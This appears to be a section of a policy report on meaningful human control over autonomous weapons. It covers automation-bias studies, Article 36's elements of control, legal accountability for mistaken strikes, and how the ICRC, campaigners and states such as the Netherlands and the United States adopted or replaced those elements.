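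Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. This figure is not a rate of automation bias, because people who are bad at a task may be wise to take advice, and these participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance. The changes made by those who had done poorly in practice and then received the AI's advice are more telling. Among those who knew least about AI, only about half of the changes between a right and a wrong answer were improvements, roughly what one would expect from people who followed the advice without being able to tell when it was wrong. Among those who knew most, nearly 70% were improvements.

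In the researchers' model, people with some background in AI had a 25% chance of switching in response to the AI's advice, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice. Participants with a perfect practice score also switched more often when the AI was described as well tested (about 20% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (16%), although the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If operators behave similarly, a weapon's certificate of approval could make them check it less.

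Participants in the experiment gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator at a prompt sees the machine's suggestion first and may never form her own opinion. This suggests that the experiment understates the problem. On the other hand, nobody's life depended on the answers. A well-trained human analyst also persuaded people to switch more often than a well-tested AI did, so some of the deference was to expertise rather than to machines.

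Horowitz and Kahn justified using the general public by saying there was no reason to expect trained personnel to differ at this task. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with a similar sample of the public, and finds the cadets less susceptible to automation bias and better calibrated in their views of AI. The paper credits training with reducing the risk, but the comparison alone cannot establish this because West Point also selects its cadets. The difference still makes it unsafe to predict officers' behaviour from the public's results. The paper also finds that correcting excessive trust in AI does not automatically correct excessive distrust, and warns that automation bias is not the only risk of military decision aids. Decisions at the top of the organisation can matter more than an individual operator's bias, as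 the Patriot accidents suggest.

Van den Bosch and his colleagues at TNO tested how the division of work affects control. In February 2021, 21 people without medical training played a doctor in a simulated pandemic. They had to assign patients to three intensive-care beds, six ward beds or treatment at home. Each participant dealt with four series of 16 patients:

- alone;
- with advice from a program;
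- by dividing the patients with the program;
- by leaving all the patients to a program that had its instructions beforehand.

A medical expert had determined which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines. Only 54% did, partly because there were often too few beds to follow the guidelines. Compliance was highest when the person and the program divided the patients, and next highest when the program gave advice. When the program decided everything, compliance was not significantly better than when people worked alone. But participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the four arrangements. Operators' reports that they felt in control are therefore poor evidence that they were, though the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real difference.

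Van den Bosch and colleagues had also given the program a model of each participant's moral values, much as TNO's position paper proposes for saturation attacks. The resulting decisions showed no measurable connection with those values. The decisions people made on their own showed none either, so the problem may be how the researchers elicited the values. Still, the result does not support the idea that a machine can carry out its user's moral judgement in her absence. The experiment also reveals little about 40-second decisions, because participants said they felt little pressure, even though the researchers had arranged a rapid flow of patients to create it.

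### Article 36's questions, and what testers can measure

In its November 2017 paper on weapon reviews, Article 36 listed four questions for reviewers under this element. The main one is whether the system provides enough capacity for intervention once it is active. The others are how long it may operate and how many times it may apply force; whether it reports enough back for a commander, given what else she knows, to make an informed decision about letting it continue; and whether she can switch it off or change its settings. All four concern the second half of the element, intervention. The paper's separate questions about information cover part of the first half, such as whether a commander can know enough to start an attack, but none covers whether the system encourages her to think before starting one.

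The question about reporting back is the most useful of the four. If a munition sends only its position and battery level, its operator will never have a reason to use the off switch, however well it works. This question and the one about switching the weapon off refer to a commander, which narrows but does not close the loophole for machine intervention that Roff and Moyes left in 2016, because the main question does not specify who or what must be able to intervene. The questions also do not cover how many weapons one person will supervise, or what happens when the enemy jams the link. A weapon could therefore pass when tested on a quiet range with one attentive operator, but fail in combat.

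Testers could measure the capacity to intervene fairly easily. They would start the weapon, send the stop command at random moments, and record how often and how quickly it stops. By the rule for failure-free trials, about 300 successes in a row would support a failure rate below 1% in the conditions tested. Testers could repeat the trials with jamming. Article 36 set no threshold, but an obvious one is that the operator must be able to receive the picture, judge it and stop the weapon in less time than remains before impact, for as many targets as may come up at once. Reviewers could apply this threshold to both a gun and a loitering munition without setting a universal number of seconds.

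An inspector can only partly assess the start of an attack. A log can record who activated the weapon, when, and how old her latest picture was, and the inspector could check that age against a limit if a government set one. It is harder to tell from a log whether the operator exercised judgement. An approval after two seconds is suspicious in a crowded street, but one after 40 seconds may mean only that she was looking at another screen.

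Testers could get closer to measuring judgement by planting mistakes. In an exercise with 100 prompts, 10 of which point to civilian vehicles, an operator who approves everything is right 90% of the time, so testers should count how many of the 10 she rejects and how many genuine targets she rejects along with them. An operator who rejects nine of the 10 and few genuine targets is clearly exercising some judgement. One weakness of the test, which is hard to remove, is that an operator who knows about the planted mistakes will look for them, while in war she may see hundreds of correct prompts before the first wrong one.

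## Accountability for the attack and for the system behind it

When an operator in war fails to catch a mistaken prompt, someone has to find out why and decide who is accountable. In April 2013, Article 36 named only the people who plan and carry out an attack. Moyes's background paper for Article 36 (2016) adds the people who make and maintain the technology, and those who supply information about the attack's aim and surroundings.

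The addition is sensible because a commander can do everything right and still destroy the wrong vehicle if a technician loads an outdated target profile or an intelligence officer reports that a busy road is empty. Moyes expected any investigation to start from the human decision to activate the weapon, but accepted that the fault might lie elsewhere.

Both 2016 papers call for accountability "to a certain standard", but neither defines that standard. Roff and Moyes come closest, saying that people should share liability equitably and that sanctions should match both the wrongdoing (intentional or not) and the severity of the harm. These two measures can conflict. If a technician's typing error kills forty people, the wrong is small but the harm is very great, and Roff and Moyes give no guidance on which should count for more.

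### Blame afterwards and care beforehand

Roff and Moyes give accountability two roles. After an attack, it places responsibility on human beings, which requires that investigators can identify everyone who acted and everyone who could have intervened but did not. Before an attack, it gives people who expect to face consequences a reason to take care. This second role also affects the many attacks in which nothing goes wrong.

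The paper offers no evidence for the second role, and much depends on which mistakes an army punishes. If it disciplines operators who wrongly overrule the machine but excuses those who wrongly follow it, a prudent operator will approve every prompt. In 2003, established practice in Patriot units already favoured the automated settings, and fear of blame could easily have strengthened that practice.

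### Four forms of responsibility

Lawyers use "accountability" for several things that have different defendants and different tests.

| Form | Who answers | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Individual criminal responsibility | A person who commits or takes part in a war crime | The act, together with intent or, for some crimes, recklessness |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime; effective control over the subordinate; that the superior knew or should have known; failure to prevent or punish |
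| State responsibility | The state | Conduct attributable to the state that breaches one of its international obligations |
| Manufacturer liability | A company | Negligence or, under strict liability, a defect; and that it caused the harm |

Sources disagree about whether recklessness belongs in the first row. Crootof (2016) writes in *War torts* that war crimes must be "willful", so a prosecutor must show intent or recklessness, depending on the violation. Roff and Moyes write that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities. If they are right, criminal law covers even fewer mistakes than Crootof allows.

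### A civilian lorry that fitted the target profile

Suppose a commander activates a munition that has passed its trials. She has set a search area and a time limit, and her latest information shows no civilian traffic. A farmer then drives his lorry into the area. The lorry's engine heat and shape fit the target profile, so the munition strikes it and kills him. No one intended or foresaw this.

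The commander helped cause the death by activating the weapon, but causing a death is not enough for a conviction. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causation from attribution, which also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. The commander had none of these. Crootof concludes that no one can or should be criminally liable in such a case.

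The answer could change with what the commander knew. Even 300 trials without a mistake would be consistent with a failure rate just below 1%. At that rate, with 50 civilian lorries in the search area, the chance of at least one mistaken strike is just under 40%. A commander who had read the test report and could see 50 lorries on her screen could hardly call the farmer's death unforeseeable. If the court accepts recklessness, a prosecutor might then argue that she had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

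Command responsibility does not apply here because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a munition has no intentions and so cannot commit one. According to the 2015 Human Rights Watch report on accountability, the rest of the test is also hard to meet, since a superior must have known or had reason to know of the crime. The doctrine would apply if a sergeant had deliberately drawn the search area around a market and the commander had let him, because the sergeant would then have committed the crime.

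Roff and Moyes therefore want lawyers to treat the weapon as a tool, so that they examine people's orders instead of the machine's behaviour. They also mention Roff's analogy with the marine mammals that navies use to find mines and divers. A handler who fails to train and care for such an animal may be guilty of dereliction of duty. The analogy is useful because dereliction depends on whether the commander did her job, so a prosecutor need not show that she meant to kill anyone. However, the commander in this case had done her job.

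State responsibility does not in itself require a guilty mind. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that a state could in theory be responsible for its agent's violation of any applicable rule of the law of war, whereas criminal responsibility covers only certain serious violations. Attributing a violation to a state can be difficult when the state works through outsiders. Human Rights Watch notes that in 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to hold the United States responsible for the abuses of the contra rebels in Nicaragua, because the United States lacked "effective control" of the operations. This difficulty does not arise with a commander in the regular army, since article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces.

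Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories under which a strike could count as the weapon's own act. For the strike on the lorry, it seems enough that a soldier activated the weapon. It is harder to establish whether anyone breached a rule. Article 57 requires feasible precautions, and if the commander took them all, her government will say that the farmer died through an honest mistake in a lawful attack. The government's position is much weaker if its weapon reviewers never tested the sensor on a farm lorry. State responsibility can also cover a chain of small failures by a reviewer, an analyst and a commander, none of whom committed a crime.

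The farmer's family might sue the manufacturer instead. A post on the legal blog Rethinking SLIC points out that tort law and strict liability do not require the mental element of a crime. But the munition did not malfunction, because the lorry fitted its target profile. The family's lawyers would have to argue that the profile was defectively designed, or that the company had failed to warn the army about farm lorries. The company would reply that the ministry had ordered that profile and accepted the test results. The family would also need access to those results, which the army may well keep secret.

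### Whether there is an accountability gap

Human Rights Watch (2015) warned in *Mind the Gap* that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for deaths caused by fully autonomous weapons. Harvard Law School, whose human rights clinic co-published the report, summarises the consequences as no deterrence of future crimes and no retribution for victims. The warning concerns unintended killings; the report's author accepts in the Budapest Business Journal's *Killer Robots and the Laws of Man* that a commander who intentionally misused a robot to kill civilians might be found guilty.

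In 2016 Human Rights Watch argued that requiring meaningful human control would close the accountability gap by ensuring that someone could be punished for an unlawful act. But in the lorry case, the commander may have had all the control Article 36 asks for, and a court would still have no one to convict, because a commander can have control without intending an unlawful act. Human Rights Watch's better argument, in the same memorandum, is that if the law required meaningful human control, a commander could be criminally liable for using a weapon without it, even if nobody was hurt. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that control was missing, but the court would need a threshold for control, which Article 36 left states to set.

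A soldier who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter and shoots him also goes unpunished, so the accountability gap existed before autonomous weapons. These weapons may widen it, because one faulty target profile can cause the same mistake in every unit that uses it. The soldier can also tell investigators what he saw, whereas nobody saw the lorry before the munition struck it.

Pacholska, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute, argues that military AI creates conceptual hurdles for individual responsibility but no unique issues under the law of state responsibility. Her view is compatible with much of what Human Rights Watch says, because the two mainly discuss different defendants. Governments disagree more directly. According to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint, Russia and the United States oppose new binding instruments and regard existing law as sufficient, while other states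 want new rules to close gaps in accountability.

Crootof thinks no one should be convicted for a mistake like the one with the lorry, so she proposes a different kind of new rule. Under her "war torts", states would be liable for serious violations of the law of war even if no individual had committed a crime. This suits the case better than prosecution, because the family needs compensation and the army needs a reason to correct the target profile, and convicting a careful commander would achieve neither. But a war tort still requires a violation, so a government that could show it had taken every feasible precaution would presumably owe nothing. Only strict liability for every mistaken strike would guarantee payment. Roff and Moyes mention strict liability as a way to refine the duties of commanders and operators, but it is easier to defend if the state pays compensation than if a soldier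 goes to prison.

### The charge of circularity

Campaigners often describe accountability as a result of control. Stop Killer Robots told delegates in Geneva that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). In May 2014 Article 36 wrote of control and "concomitant responsibility and accountability". Roff and Moyes expected questions of accountability to become simpler once states require control, because the people exerting control would then clearly be responsible.

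If accountability results from control, it is odd to list it as a part of control. To judge whether people control a weapon, a reviewer would have to judge whether anyone is accountable for it, which would depend on whether anyone controls it.

One can test the objection by changing only who is liable. If a government grants a ship's gun crew immunity from prosecution, the crew still has the same gun, radar and off switch, and controls the gun as well as before. If the government makes an operator who presses "fire" at every prompt liable for each mistake, she does not learn any more about her targets. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, calls such a person a "rubber stamp" and probably "a legal and moral scapegoat". If her liability counted towards control, a government could improve its score by making her liable, even though she had no more control than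 before.

But the crew's immunity would probably matter over a year. The crew might stop checking the radar properly, and a maintenance contractor with the same immunity might sign for work he had not done. Accountability for past attacks can therefore improve control over later ones, and the argument is no longer circular, because the accountability and the control concern different attacks. Roff and Moyes introduce their elements as conditions that "enhance" human control, which fits this reading. Near the end of the paper, however, they describe the same elements as "cumulatively constituting" meaningful human control, a description open to the objection.

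The reply justifies accountability as a means of maintaining the other three elements, not as part of control over a particular attack. A treaty could therefore require accountability separately from control without losing anything, which would make it harder for a government to argue that a clear chain of blame makes up for weak control.

### The 2017 questions and the evidence an investigator needs

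In its November 2017 paper on weapon reviews, Article 36 asked reviewers to ensure "a sufficient level of accountability" in the weapon and its operating procedures, which should allow for command responsibility. It also asked them to consider which policies, procedures and administrative structures would make someone accountable for the technical performance of the system and its components.

The question about technical performance is the more useful one, because command responsibility does not cover a munition's errors. A reviewer can check whether the army has made one office responsible for the target profile and another for maintenance. But neither question covers records, and without them an investigator may know which office was responsible but have no evidence of what it did wrong.

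To explain the strike on the lorry, an investigator would need to know at least:

- who activated the munition, when, and with what limits on area and time;
- what picture of the traffic the commander had, and how old it was;
- which version of the software and target profile the munition carried;
- which sensor readings produced the match.

An army can keep the first three at headquarters. The sensor readings are on board a munition that is destroyed in the attack, so it must transmit them before impact, and the enemy may be jamming the link. If the readings are lost, investigators can still test an identical sensor on a similar lorry. This may show that such lorries generally match the profile, but it cannot rule out a fault in that particular munition.

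Armies could test all this before a war. In an exercise, testers would stage a mistaken strike and give the records to an investigator who had not been present. The system would pass if the investigator could name the person who made each decision and identify the wrong information or faulty component the testers had planted.

### Investigation and traceability in the Geneva drafts

Under the 18 December version of the Group of Governmental Experts' draft *Rolling text* (2025), states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law of war, and to take appropriate action. They must also ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command. The wording is weaker for understandable interfaces, guidance and training, which states "should" provide.

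The duty to investigate has two weaknesses. First, it applies only if an incident may involve a violation, so an army could decide that the strike on the lorry was an honest mistake and needed no inquiry. A duty to investigate every strike on a civilian object would avoid this. Second, the state would investigate itself, much as it reviews its own weapons.

The December draft does not require states to keep records. An earlier version called for the effects of these weapons to be "traceable" to those responsible for their use, and Human Rights Watch (2026) objected in January when the drafters deleted the passage. Traceability was back in the text by 1 September, when the organisation welcomed it in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Mexico also welcomed it as a foundation for accountability, according to a United Nations transcript. But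 unless a rule lists what records an army must keep and for how long, a government can call almost any weapon traceable.

The Group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the Group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026). Turkey had said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in November the CCW's parties gave the Group two more years to develop an instrument and left the instrument's legal nature open.

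Parts of this element can already be assessed in principle. An inspector can answer yes or no to whether a log is complete, whether each decision has a named owner and whether an investigation took place. But there is no inspector from outside the army, and no measure of whether the consequences for those at fault are adequate. An army could pass all three checks without ever finding anyone at fault.

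## How the Red Cross and campaigners reused the elements

Delegates to the experts' meeting of April 2016, where Article 36 presented its four elements, received a very similar list from the ICRC. In a views paper dated 11 April, the opening day, the ICRC (2016) named five "considerations that have been suggested" for working out how much human control the law of war requires:

- predictability of the weapon in its intended or expected circumstances of use;
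- reliability in the same circumstances;
- human intervention during the weapon's development, deployment and use;
- knowledge and accurate information about the weapon and the context of its use;
- accountability for how the weapon functioned.

Article 36's four elements break down into seven parts. The ICRC's list includes five of them but omits both transparency and "timely human judgement and action". The ICRC also broadened intervention to cover development, so a government could count an engineer's work on the code as human intervention.

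The ICRC named no source, but "have been suggested" means it was passing on other people's ideas. In March it had held an expert meeting in Versoix, near Geneva, with 20 states, individual experts and civil society organisations, any of whom could have supplied an item. The two lists appeared too close together for their dates to show who influenced whom, although Article 36 had asked for adequate information and accountability as early as 2013. This report classes the overlap as shared wording on its scale of uptake.

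Article 36 insisted that a human must judge every attack, and its elements were meant to serve that principle. The ICRC did not adopt it. It asked whether it is enough for a person to program a weapon within certain parameters and decide to deploy it, or whether someone must also judge each attack, and left the question open.

Human Rights Watch did the opposite in its memorandum of the same month, which quoted Article 36 by name on what control has to cover but did not reuse the list of elements. The memorandum demanded control over individual attacks without breaking control down into components, and relied on precedents instead. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, for example, prohibits anti-personnel mines that a victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates, so it bans a Claymore mine with a tripwire but not one that a soldier fires. An inspector can see a tripwire, which makes this rule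 much easier to apply than any of the four elements.

The closest copy of the ICRC's list is in a chapter by Neil Davison, an adviser in the ICRC's arms unit, in *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (UNODA, 2017). He repeated the five items, without the word "accurate", and presented them as "core components of human control" rather than as suggestions. He also wrote that control translates the user's intention into the operation of the weapon, which is very close to what Roff and Moyes had written the year before. His notes on control cite ICRC documents and a dictionary, but not Article 36, so a diplomat who followed them would have concluded that the ICRC had invented the list. That may have helped the list, if Moyes was right that some officials disliked ideas from outside government.

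### From five components to three

Davison also sorted human control by stage. During development, engineers test a weapon and set limits on its use. At activation, a commander decides to use it, knowing how it works and what is around it. During operation, someone may need to watch it and be able to stop it. Some weapons that shoot down rockets and mortars let an operator check the incoming projectile on a screen and cancel the shot. His summary of control listed tested performance, limits on use, and supervision with a potential for intervention. It left out accountability and no longer treated information as a separate element.

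The ICRC's official statements followed this shorter scheme. *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, its statement to the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts in November 2017, lists predictability, human supervision with the ability to intervene, and operational restrictions on the weapon's tasks, targets, surroundings, time frame and movement. It also requires the operator to have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings. It does not list reliability. By March 2019, the ICRC (2019) had restored reliability, pairing it with predictability in a list of three "key elements" of human control.

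The ICRC's main addition was operational restrictions, which it derived from weapons already in service. Its 2016 paper describes missile-defence guns that people control by giving them a single task, a narrow class of targets, a limited area and time of operation, and an off switch. Article 36 had named similar factors in April 2015, but the two organisations reached them separately, since both had studied existing weapons. The ICRC made limits on area and time an element in their own right, whereas in Article 36's 2016 list area and time mattered because they affect what a user can know. This was an improvement because, unlike a commander's understanding of an area, a limit such as ending a search after an hour can be imposed by order.

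The ICRC told the 2017 meeting that human control is needed because legal obligations, and accountability for them, cannot be transferred to a machine. Using accountability as a premise avoids the circularity of counting it as a part of control.

The ICRC became stricter than Article 36 on intervention. Moyes had written only that a means of intervention "may be necessary". In 2019 the ICRC said that using a weapon nobody can stop would probably be unlawful if circumstances are reasonably likely to change enough to make the attack unlawful. An artillery shell would normally pass this test, and a munition that circles over a town for two hours without a radio link would normally fail it. The rule specifies what to estimate, though someone still has to judge how likely such a change is. The ICRC also warned that supervision is not always enough, because operators may trust the machine too much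 or not know what state it is in when they have to act.

None of these texts gives a threshold. In 2016 the ICRC asked what levels of reliability and predictability are necessary. *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, its statement to the Group's second meeting, urged states to explain what "meaningful" or "effective" control entails in practice. In March 2019 the ICRC acknowledged that the necessary level of predictability is hard to quantify and again asked states for their views. It gave this lack of clarity as one reason for states to agree on limits. That makes sense, because states can agree on how long a weapon may search even if they cannot agree on how predictable it must be.

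### The campaigners' treaty elements of 2019

Article 36 was moving from describing the elements of control to proposing rules. In November 2017, it still grouped its questions for weapon reviewers under the four elements. Moyes's August 2019 paper on target profiles instead covered all weapons whose sensors determine the object to strike. He proposed prohibiting those that target people and those too complex for meaningful control.

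The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) followed in November. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic prepared it with her students. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the clinic drafted the elements and the Campaign adopted them. They divide meaningful human control into three groups of components:

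| Group | Components |
|---|---|
| Decision-making | Understanding of the surroundings; understanding of the weapon, including what it might identify as a target; enough time to deliberate |
| Technological | Predictability and reliability; the weapon's ability to send relevant information to the operator; a human's ability to intervene after activation |
| Operational | Limits on the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force, on the duration and area of operation, and on types of target |

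Article 36's technological element is split between two groups. Predictability and reliability are still properties of the weapon, but transparency now means that the operator understands how the weapon functions. A gun with a clear manual that nobody has read would rightly fail on this component. The information element has lost its first part, which covered the outcome the user wants and the consequences she wants to avoid. The demand for timely judgement has become two demands, one for enough time to think and one for a short interval between the legal assessment and the strike. These conflict, since a commander who takes longer to think may be relying on older information.

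The Campaign explicitly requires that "a human" be able to intervene, which rules out intervention by a machine, a possibility Roff and Moyes had left open. Accountability is not one of the components, but the Campaign mentions it as a reason for requiring control, because it would be hard, and arguably unjust, to hold people liable for what a weapon beyond their control does.

The Campaign does not credit Article 36 with the list, although Article 36 is a founding member. The Campaign cites the ICRC's 2019 statement for the definitions of predictability and reliability, and Moyes's later paper on target profiles for the treaty's scope and the ban on weapons that target people. In February 2020 Docherty published questions and answers under the same title, citing Article 36's April 2016 paper only for the advantages of the word "meaningful". She says the components come from international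 discussions and expert publications. By then so many people had used words such as "predictability" and "intervention" that the list can be graded no higher than shared wording.

The proposed treaty would have a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, two prohibitions like those Moyes had suggested, and positive obligations for all other weapons that select and engage targets. These obligations could include minimum standards of predictability and reliability, or limits on time and area. The Campaign proposed no figures, but it wanted states to report on how they carry out the treaty, along with verification measures or a cooperative compliance mechanism. With these, someone outside an army would check its weapons, which Article 36's 2016 list did not provide for.

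Docherty rejected the objection that "meaningful human control" is too abstract for a treaty. She argued that lawyers already work with "effective control" in the rules on command responsibility, and that courts and commentators make such terms clearer over time. This is true of terms that come before courts; the International Court of Justice could apply a test of effective control to American support for the contras because Nicaragua sued. But a ministry's decision to buy a munition seldom leads to a lawsuit, so clarifying "meaningful human control" could take decades.

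She did say that a person who merely flips a switch to turn on a weapon does not have meaningful control. She thought people do seem to have it over the Israeli Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, which shoot down missiles and rockets within tight parameters in relatively controlled surroundings and allow a human override. Nearly all the weapons governments argue about fall between these two cases.

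### A ban that does not depend on control

The ban on weapons that target people has no counterpart in Article 36's 2016 list. Suppose a sentry gun at a border fires at anyone who crosses a line. It is predictable and reliable, its operators understand it and know the area well, they can stop it in time, and an investigator could establish who is responsible for each shot. If these conditions are sufficient, the gun is under meaningful human control by the 2016 list. The Campaign would still prohibit it, because its paper applies the ban to such weapons "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control".

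Its reason is dignity. A weapon of this kind represents people by their weight, heat or sound, and kills them based on that data. An obvious objection is that a weapon that strikes tanks also kills their crews, who have no more chance of being treated as human beings than the people at the border had. The ICRC had noticed this difficulty, and said in its 2018 statement to the Group that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons against people and might even restrict those against objects, depending on the risk to human life.

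The law of war provides a better argument for drawing the line at people. Tanks are military by nature, so an attacker whose sensor recognises one knows most of what they need to know. Recognising a human being tells the attacker hardly anything, since the person may be a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2016 that telling them apart can depend on tone of voice and body language. However, a much better sensor would weaken this argument, and it is also weak where no civilians can be present. A government that wants a permanent ban would still need the argument from dignity.

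### The ICRC's rules of 2021

After a joint report with SIPRI (2020) on how to put human control into practice, the ICRC published a new position in May 2021. It recommended that states adopt legally binding rules of three kinds:

- a prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- a prohibition on autonomous weapons that apply force against people;
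- for all others, limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, together with requirements for human supervision and timely intervention.

It suggested, for example, that states could allow these weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

The Campaign's treaty also has two bans and a set of limits, but the ICRC did not need to borrow that structure. It had already said in 2018 that ethical concerns might rule out weapons against people, and in March 2019 that a weapon unpredictable by design would be unlawful. Both statements came before Moyes's paper on target profiles. The resemblance is best graded as a parallel idea between organisations that had attended the same meetings for years.

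| Part of Article 36's 2016 list | ICRC, April 2016 | ICRC, March 2019 | ICRC, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Listed | Listed | A ban on weapons without it |
| Reliability | Listed | Listed | No rule of its own |
| Transparency | Not listed | Mentioned under predictability | Part of the same ban |
| Accurate information | Listed | Part of supervision | No rule of its own |
| Timely judgement and action | Not listed | A reason for operational constraints | A purpose of the limits on duration, area and scale |
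| Timely intervention | Listed, without "timely" | Listed | Required |
| Accountability | Listed | Not listed | No rule |

Predictability and intervention carried over most fully. Transparency was missing from the ICRC's first list but returned in the requirement that people can understand and explain a weapon's effects. Reliability is the most surprising omission. An army may fully understand a weapon that strikes the wrong vehicle one time in twenty, and may be able to predict its error rate very well, so the first prohibition might not cover it. The limits on where and for how long people use the weapon would reduce the number of mistakes, but no rule requires it to be more reliable.

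In its October 2025 paper on autonomous weapons and the law of war, the ICRC still wants an international instrument that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts others. Reliability remains part of its reasoning, since it says that the risk of striking the wrong person or object depends on a weapon's reliability in the specific circumstances and on the predictability of its effects. It expressly leaves the challenges for accountability outside the paper's scope. Its definition of an autonomous weapon uses the term "target profile", which Article 36 also uses, though the note to the definition cites only an earlier ICRC submission. The term is plain enough that others could have come up with it independently, but it may well be a more lasting contribution from Article 36 than its list of elements.

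Article 36 used the ICRC's 2021 position to press for negotiations. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, it pointed to a report of munitions programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. Article 36 wanted the next CCW review conference to move directly to negotiations and, if it did not, wanted states to start negotiating on their own. It did not have to defend its four elements to make this case, because its own proposals by then had much the same structure as the ICRC's.

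### Whether the rules are easier to check

One can compare the list of 2016 with the rules of 2021 by applying both to the same weapons. Article 36's list requires a judgement of sufficiency on each element for every weapon. The ICRC's rules often need only one or two facts:

| Weapon and use | Result under the ICRC's rules of 2021 |
|---|---|
| A ship's gun that fires at missiles over an empty sea, with an operator watching | Probably allowed, within limits on time and area |
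| A sentry gun that fires at people who cross a line | Prohibited |
| A munition that searches 25 square kilometres of farmland for tanks for an hour | Not allowed if states adopt the suggested limit to places without civilians |

The munition in the last row resembles the one in the earlier calculation, with an expected four false matches in an hour. Under Article 36's list, someone would have to decide whether four are too many, whereas the suggested limit would rule out this use simply because there are civilians on the farmland. The limit also excludes uses in which the expected number of mistakes is very small, and an army fighting in farming country will object. The ICRC offered it only as an example, so states could choose a looser one, but they would then need to decide how many false matches are too many.

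The prohibition on unpredictable weapons is hardly easier to check than the element it came from. It repeats the word "sufficiently" and so leaves the same gap that Article 36 left in 2016. The ban clearly covers only weapons that set their own goals or change their functioning after deployment. The ICRC called these inherently unpredictable in 2019, since whatever a user had assessed at launch would no longer apply. A classifier trained beforehand and then left unchanged is much harder to place. The ICRC said of learned programs in general that nobody can explain their functioning and that testers therefore cannot verify their performance. The second claim is too strong, since trials without failures put an upper bound on the failure rate, though only under the conditions sampled. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the ban covers a munition that uses such a classifier.

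Inspectors could check the ban on targeting people more easily, at least for simple weapons. A mine that explodes under a load of 10 kg clearly fails, because a person would set it off. Testers could remove a drone's warhead and have people walk past its camera, but a technician might load a different target profile the next day. Inspectors would therefore need access to the software and a record of every update, and armies are likely to refuse both.

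Limits on duration and area are the easiest to check. A weapon can record when someone activated it, where it went and when it stopped. States have agreed on a numerical limit before, in the one-hour rule of 1907 for drifting mines. In 2021 the ICRC proposed no figures and left states to negotiate how long an autonomous weapon may search and over how large an area.

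## How states reused or replaced the elements

### Support for a phrase, 2014 to 2017

Diplomats took up Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" much faster than its list of key elements. At the first CCW meeting of experts, in May 2014, Norway spoke of weapons that attack people without meaningful human control, sharing the phrase but not the list. Germany called weapons that decide over life and death with no possibility of human intervention unacceptable, a parallel idea that touches only the element of intervention. Human Rights Watch counted at least 27 states in 2015, but it included any reference to human control, so the count is poor evidence that any state had used the list.

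The Netherlands gave "meaningful human control" more content than most states did. Its working paper for the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts, in November 2017, placed such control in the wider process of planning an attack, in which people choose the targets and the weapon, decide when and where to use it, and estimate the civilian harm before launch. These steps cover much of what Article 36 asks for under information and judgement. But the Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon includes the condition that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. The definition therefore excludes any weapon that a person can switch off during an attack, and intervention cannot be part of control over the weapons it includes. The paper uses Article 36's phrase, but its content at most parallels Article 36's elements.

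In a joint paper for the same meeting, France and Germany proposed a political declaration stating that people should keep making the ultimate decisions about lethal force and exert "sufficient control" over their weapons. Moyes had said the year before that "sufficient" and three other adjectives were no clearer than "meaningful", and the joint paper did not make "sufficient" any clearer.

Britain pledged human control in 2013 without defining it, then called for a definition at the 2016 and 2017 meetings. Its own attempt, a 2018 working paper on "human machine touchpoints", spread control across a weapon's whole life, from research and trials to the choice of a target. This idea also parallels Article 36's elements. It sensibly includes engineers, whose decisions limit what a commander can do later. But engineers work on every weapon, so a long list of touchpoints is not enough to distinguish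 a weapon under control from one that is not.

### Judgment instead of control

The United States preferred the word "judgment" to "control". A 2012 Pentagon directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", and American diplomats have defended that wording in Geneva.

The United States explained its choice of the word "appropriate" in a working paper on human-machine interaction for the Group's August 2018 meeting. A commander uses a weapon to achieve one result and avoid others, so in the US view, what matters is whether the weapon carries out that intention. Automation can help with this. For example, a missile that steers itself to a tank parked beside a house may be more likely to spare the house than one a gunner steers by hand, even though the gunner controls every metre of its flight. In that case,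 a rule requiring manual control would make the army use the worse weapon. The right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances, so the United States declined to fix a level.

The American paper also discusses an operator who approves by reflex any strike a machine recommends. Article 36 used such an operator as an example of someone who presses the button without having control. The United States used the example to show that an operator can have control but fail to exercise judgment. They largely agree on what the operator does wrong, but disagree about whether to call it a lack of control or a lack of judgment.

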